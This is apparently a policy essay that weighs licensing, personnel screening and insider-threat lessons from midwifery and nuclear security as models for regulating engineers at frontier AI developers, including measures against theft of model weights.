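Licensing midwives protected mothers under fairly unusual conditions. People largely agreed on what a competent midwife should do, each midwife did much the same job many times, others could see the result, and she alone was responsible for it.

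| Condition | Midwife around 1920 | Engineer at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed competence | Keep clean, recognise danger signs, call a doctor in time | Agreed for some tasks, such as guarding model weights |
| Repeated, similar tasks | About 28 births a year in New York City | Large training runs are few, and methods keep changing |
| Visible outcomes | Officials counted deaths up to 42 days after the birth | A theft or a hidden flaw may go unnoticed for months |
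| One accountable person | The midwife, alone in the client's home | Hundreds of staff and AI agents share the work |

AI development meets the first condition in part. The midwives' training was often very simple and consisted largely of what not to do, so a licence can be useful before the science is complete. Engineers could similarly learn to limit access to model weights, keep records, and never switch off a safeguard without a second person's approval. But scientists already knew how to prevent puerperal fever, and licensing only spread that knowledge to people who lacked it. Licensing can't do the same for frontier models, because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe.

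The next two conditions matter because a regulator has to learn from experience. Even in midwifery, an inspector could learn little from one midwife's record, because at the average death rate a midwife who attended 28 births a year would lose a mother about once in five and a half years. Anderson and colleagues could measure the effect of licensing only because they had records of millions of births.

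Researchers could not realistically detect a similar effect in AI. Suppose that ten developers each release five important models a year, that each release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and that licensing reduces this chance by 7.5 per cent, as it did for deaths in childbirth. By a standard statistical formula, researchers would need about 270,000 releases with licensing and another 270,000 without it to detect the difference reliably. At 50 releases a year, that would take more than 10,000 years. A licensing board would therefore have to judge engineers by smaller, more frequent events, such as failed safeguards and security lapses. The incident reports that California now requires could begin such a record, though they cover only critical incidents and come from companies, not individuals.

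A named signatory for each training run, as in construction, would meet the last condition. But a frontier developer is more like a hospital than a midwife working alone, and modern hospitals operate without such a signatory. Because dozens of people may treat one patient, states license the hospital as well as its doctors.

Chemists at pharmaceutical companies are a closer comparison to AI engineers than doctors are, because they help make the product, whereas doctors use drugs that others have made. American states license doctors and pharmacists but not these chemists. The FDA inspects the chemists' companies and tests the companies' claims about each drug. It can also ban individuals from working for drug companies, a power that Congress strengthened in 1992 after generic drug manufacturers bribed FDA staff and submitted false data.

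A similar power over AI would let a regulator exclude an executive who had falsified safety tests, or an engineer who had deliberately disabled a safeguard, without making thousands of others sit an exam. It would require proof of misconduct and a right of appeal, but not a definition of a competent AI engineer. It could not prevent a first offence, and a first offence such as stealing a model's weights may be enough to do the damage.

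## Does screening people prevent insider harm? Evidence from nuclear security

Operators of nuclear weapons sites and nuclear power plants try to identify dangerous employees before they commit a first offence. The United States has done this since the 1940s, and few other employers have screened as many people as closely for as long.

### Layers of screening

The Atomic Energy Act bars people from secret information about nuclear weapons until the government has investigated them. Investigators for a Q clearance, the higher of the Energy Department's two clearances, check an applicant's debts, drug use, criminal record and foreign contacts, and interview people who know the applicant.

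A Q clearance alone doesn't allow someone to handle a nuclear weapon, or the largest stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium (the kind that can fuel a bomb). She must also join the Human Reliability Program, which the Department of Energy (2004) created from two older schemes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) requires four reviews every year. Her supervisor assesses her behaviour, medical staff examine her, a manager weighs the results, and a security specialist reviews her file. She must also take surprise drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and has two hours to appear for them. After five days of sick leave, she must see the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties. She must also report signs of unreliability in her colleagues and herself, such as recurring money troubles or unusual stress.

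The regulation also limits screening. Before nominating a new kind of job for the programme, a manager must consider whether physical or administrative controls would make screening unnecessary, and adopt them if practicable. An AI company could apply the same rule. If an engineer can copy model weights only because the folder holding them is unrestricted, the company should restrict the folder before investigating her finances.

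The armed forces have run their own Personnel Reliability Program since the early 1960s. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) now sets its mandatory procedures. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong.

Civilian power plants have lighter rules. Before a worker can walk around a plant without an escort, the operator must confirm his identity, check his work history, credit and criminal record, and arrange a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for changes in his behaviour, and the operator repeats the credit and criminal checks at least every five years. Foreigners can qualify too, and in February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) published guidance on access for those without permanent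 residence.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed loosening parts of this system, with more flexible rules on plant access and fewer random drug tests for most plant employees. The commission expects the changes to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Nobody can produce a similar figure for the sabotage that the existing rules have prevented, so the benefits of loosening them are much easier to measure than the risks.

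The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's revised programme also cuts routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and ends the separate inspection of how plants authorise access, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commission says its inspectors will still examine samples of plants' work on access control, training and fitness for duty.

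*Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a Department of Energy rule, would end the Human Reliability Program's regulations after five years unless the Energy Secretary renewed them. Many of the department's other regulations would have a one-year limit. The rule was due to take effect in July unless it met serious objections.

### The people removed

The best figures cover the military programme. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the programme's annual totals from 1975 to 1990.

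| Year | People in the programme | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years, officials removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of the removals and alcohol for 11 per cent. The rest had been convicted of offences, neglected their duties, shown a poor attitude, or developed mental or behavioural problems. All of them had passed the initial screening, which is a strong argument for continuing to check people after hiring them.

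The removal rate fell in the 1980s. Abrams thinks this was mainly because the armed forces adopted widespread urine tests and a zero-tolerance drug policy. But Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, suspects that the tests led some people to switch to LSD, which no cheap urine test could detect. If so, some users avoided detection by taking a drug that could disrupt their judgement more than marijuana did.

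By the end of 2016 the programme had shrunk to 10,603 people, and a separate Air Force scheme covered another 36,464 security staff, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Reviews in 2014 found the screening too complex and the inspections so frequent that units focused on passing them instead of on whether their people were reliable.

These figures show that the military took screening seriously, but not how many disasters it prevented, because most of the people removed would probably never have caused one.

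### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Heavy drinking is common and fairly visible. Spies are much harder to find, even with a test that seems accurate, because they are rare and try to behave normally.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the lie detector, which records breathing, pulse and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The council called the evidence for it "scanty and scientifically weak". The statistician who chaired the study explained the problem in a press statement, also titled *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), using the example of an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

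| How the agency sets the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | About 40 |

With the first setting, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies but also fails 16 per cent of the 9,990 innocent employees.

Spies as a share of those who fail: 8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = 0.5 per cent

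The agency would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy it found. A far better test, which caught 99 per cent of spies and failed only 1 per cent of innocent people, would still fail about 100 innocent employees along with the ten spies.

The same arithmetic explains why reliability programmes are better at detecting drink and drug problems. If 500 of the 10,000 employees had a drinking problem, a test as accurate as the polygraph in the first example would find 400 of them and wrongly flag 1,520 others. About one in five of those flagged would have the problem, and a doctor could examine everyone flagged in a reasonable time.

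An AI company can reduce the number of false alarms by screening fewer people. About 640 innocent people would fail such a test if the company gave it to all 4,000 employees, but only about eight would fail if it tested just the 50 who could move model weights. The company could investigate eight people properly, although a thief who had learned to beat the test would still pass.

The council's example assumes that none of the spies tries to beat the polygraph. Fienberg accepted that the test might deter people who believe in it, but warned that officials who trust it too much may neglect other precautions. Congress had told the Energy Department to take the study into account when it revised its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The department narrowed its routine testing in 2006, but a polygraph can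 still be part of the counterintelligence check for some jobs in the Human Reliability Program.

### Four insiders

Screening failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, from giving the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic bomb project in 1941. The British security service had a report from the German authorities that called him a communist, but gave it too little weight because of its source and because the project needed physicists. When Fuchs moved to the American project, officials there relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Western officials discovered his spying only in 1949, when they decoded old Soviet messages.

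In 1972, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He had only a limited clearance, but his employer let him translate secret documents. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious when he saw centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and reported him, but the people he warned acted too slowly. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. He went on to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and sell the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

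In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson bombed the Koeberg nuclear plant near Cape Town for the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. He had stolen the plans while working at the plant earlier, and he took another job there to carry out the attack. The reactors weren't yet running and, as he had intended, nobody was hurt. A check for debts or drug use would not have revealed his politics, but a thorough search at the gate might have found the four mines he smuggled in.

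In August 2014 someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 litres of oil from the turbine, which overheated and broke down. The plant stayed shut for more than four months. Investigators have never publicly named a culprit, but it was almost certainly someone who had been screened and given access. They also learned that a man who had passed a security check to work at Doel had left in 2012 to fight in Syria, though nobody has connected him with the sabotage. After the incident, the operator installed more cameras and made staff enter some areas in pairs.

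### Warnings that went nowhere

The most useful general study, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), collects failures from nuclear sites, armies, banks and spy agencies. It reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Yet many managers believe that a background check is enough protection. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years.

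Colleagues often notice that something is wrong but don't report it. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and spoke of a coming holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

In a worse case, in January 1990, a technician at the submarine base in Bangor, Washington, who was certified to work with nuclear missiles, shot three people dead and then killed himself. Abrams reports that others knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors never heard about it. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) found that supervisors rarely learned of problems from colleagues' reports, and that the military's directive did not require such reports. The Pentagon's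 draft of a new directive made reporting mandatory.

People have good reasons not to report a colleague. They may like him, fear a long investigation, or expect him to move elsewhere soon. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. That figure is less useful than it looks because it leaves out harmless employees who caused similar worry. If one employee in ten causes such worry in a given year, a company of 4,000 would have 400 reports to examine.

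The same study found that 92 per cent of the sabotage followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. Such setbacks are easier to act on, because a company can remove someone's access before telling them they have lost their job, and can give unhappy employees a complaints process they trust.

The two-person rule also has limits. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves took £26 million from a bank vault that two managers had to open together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the managers' families and forced both men to help. Background checks on the managers would not have prevented the theft. Dumas adds that groups can be less reliable than individuals, partly because subordinates hide bad news from their superiors.

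Insiders can also study the defences. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Staff at one Russian institute turned off the better of two radiation detectors every Thursday because a neighbouring building triggered it, so any employee who wanted to steal uranium would have known when that detector was off.

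Bunn and Sagan looked for failures, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often screening succeeds. The cases do show that screening should never be the only defence, and that a company needs to test whether people follow its rules. Contractors at Y-12, an American weapons plant, once earned excellent scores in mock attacks because their managers had told them which buildings the attackers would target.

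### Counting the uranium

A nuclear thief usually has to remove something that someone else can weigh. Plant operators compare their records with what they measure.

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and ends with 209, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Staff then have to find out whether it is stuck in the pipes, someone measured badly, or someone stole it.

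The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. It also sets a goal for how quickly its inspectors should detect a loss of that size.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
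| Plutonium, separated from used fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Smirnov's case shows the weakness and the strength of this system. He stole small amounts that stayed within the losses the plant treated as normal, so its accounting never detected the theft, and the police caught him by chance. But the uranium he stole contained only about 1.35 kilograms of uranium-235, a twentieth of a significant quantity. To build a weapon, he or a buyer would have needed about 18 more hauls of that size, each with some risk of discovery, as well as the necessary skill.

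The accounts are much less precise at large plants. A factory that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japanese officials said their Tokai plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than their calculations predicted. They later accounted for most of the gap, some of which was plutonium that had gone into waste. Operators therefore also use seals, cameras and radiation detectors. These can fail too. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which researchers defeated all 120 types of seal they tried, in about five minutes each on average.

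Still, when material is scarce, a security team has several chances to catch a thief whom vetting missed. The thief has to get past the detectors, his colleagues may notice a shortage, and the police can look for an object that exists in only one place.

None of these later chances would have helped against Fuchs or Khan, who took information, or against the saboteurs at Koeberg and Doel, who took nothing from the plants' stocks. Stealing model weights is much closer to what Fuchs did, because a stock-check would find nothing missing and the first complete copy gives the thief everything. Governments can count chips, but they can't work out from that who has a copy of a model.

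A developer can make weights slower to steal, and so a little more like uranium, by limiting how fast data can leave its secure network. If the only route out carried one megabit a second, the 400-gigabyte file in the earlier example would take about 37 days to send instead of less than an hour, which would give a security team time to notice. The company would need a separate, closely monitored route for customers' answers, since a popular service sends out far more data than such a slow connection could carry. It would also have to keep portable drives away from the machines.

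### When vetting goes wrong

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, citing his old communist associations and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission had known about most of those associations when it cleared him in 1947.

At Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing, the board had read FBI files that his lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission then voted four to one to revoke the clearance, a day before it would have expired. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

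The case points to a risk in vetting AI researchers. Officials or managers who dislike an engineer's views on safety could find something in her past to justify removing her. A fair scheme would forbid them to treat professional disagreement as a sign of disloyalty.

The Wen Ho Lee case is harder to judge. Investigators suspected Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, of giving China the design of a warhead. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but in 1999 they indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling secrets, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the way the government had treated him. Many Asian-American scientists believed that investigators had singled him out for his ancestry.

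But Lee had copied secret weapons codes onto portable tapes, which was a serious breach. Bunn and Sagan note that Lee said he wanted a backup to help him with later consulting work. His December 1998 polygraph added to the confusion, because examiners first reported that he had passed and the FBI then read the same charts differently. A system that blocked or recorded large copies would have exposed the breach early, whatever Lee's motive or ancestry.

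The Human Reliability Program gives employees much better protection than Oppenheimer had. Managers must explain a revocation in writing, though they may withhold parts of the report. The employee has 20 working days to ask for a hearing, where she can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. If she loses, she can ask a senior official to review the decision. A temporary removal is not in itself a reason to cut her pay. This rule also makes colleagues less reluctant to report a problem.

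The rules still favour the government. The employee must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify restoring her certification, and the judge must resolve any doubt against her. Courts offer little further help with clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a labourer at a base for nuclear submarines, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an employment board could not review whether the refusal was justified. Such limits may be acceptable for a few thousand jobs with access to nuclear weapons, but they would be much harder to defend for a whole profession whose members had no other employers to turn to.

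### Secret from birth

Vetting controls only the people an institution lets in. The Atomic Energy Act also covers outsiders, because it treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He admitted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a bomb, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

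Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. As with the encryption cases of the 1990s, no appeals court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

A law that made dangerous AI methods born secret would face the same difficulty, and it would cover many more people. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a government's resources even after someone has published the idea, so keeping the idea secret was never the main obstacle to building one. A training method that lets a small company build a dangerous model would be more worth hiding. But thousands of researchers work on similar problems, and several could discover the method independently without knowing they had broken the law.

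### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists went months without proper pay. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Background checks were useless against this risk because the scientists already had the knowledge and their old employer could no longer afford to keep them.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar centre opened in Ukraine. The centres gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. The Moscow programme had supported more than 70,000 people by the time Russia left it in 2015.

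Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work in rogue states. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but grants from Russian sources made no such difference.

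This evidence is encouraging but limited. Someone who tells a researcher he would consider a job in North Korea may never take one, and someone who plans to go may not admit it. The Western organisations that chose whom to fund may also have picked people who were already friendlier to the West. The money did not always reach the right people either. In 2007 Congress's auditors found that more than half of the scientists paid by a related Energy Department programme had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

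Grants of this size would hardly influence engineers at frontier developers, who already earn far more. They might matter after a crash in AI investment, if a laboratory closed and left hundreds of people with valuable knowledge looking for work. A government could then offer them jobs in public research or in testing other companies' models. It would have to move faster than the Moscow centre, which did not begin work until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.
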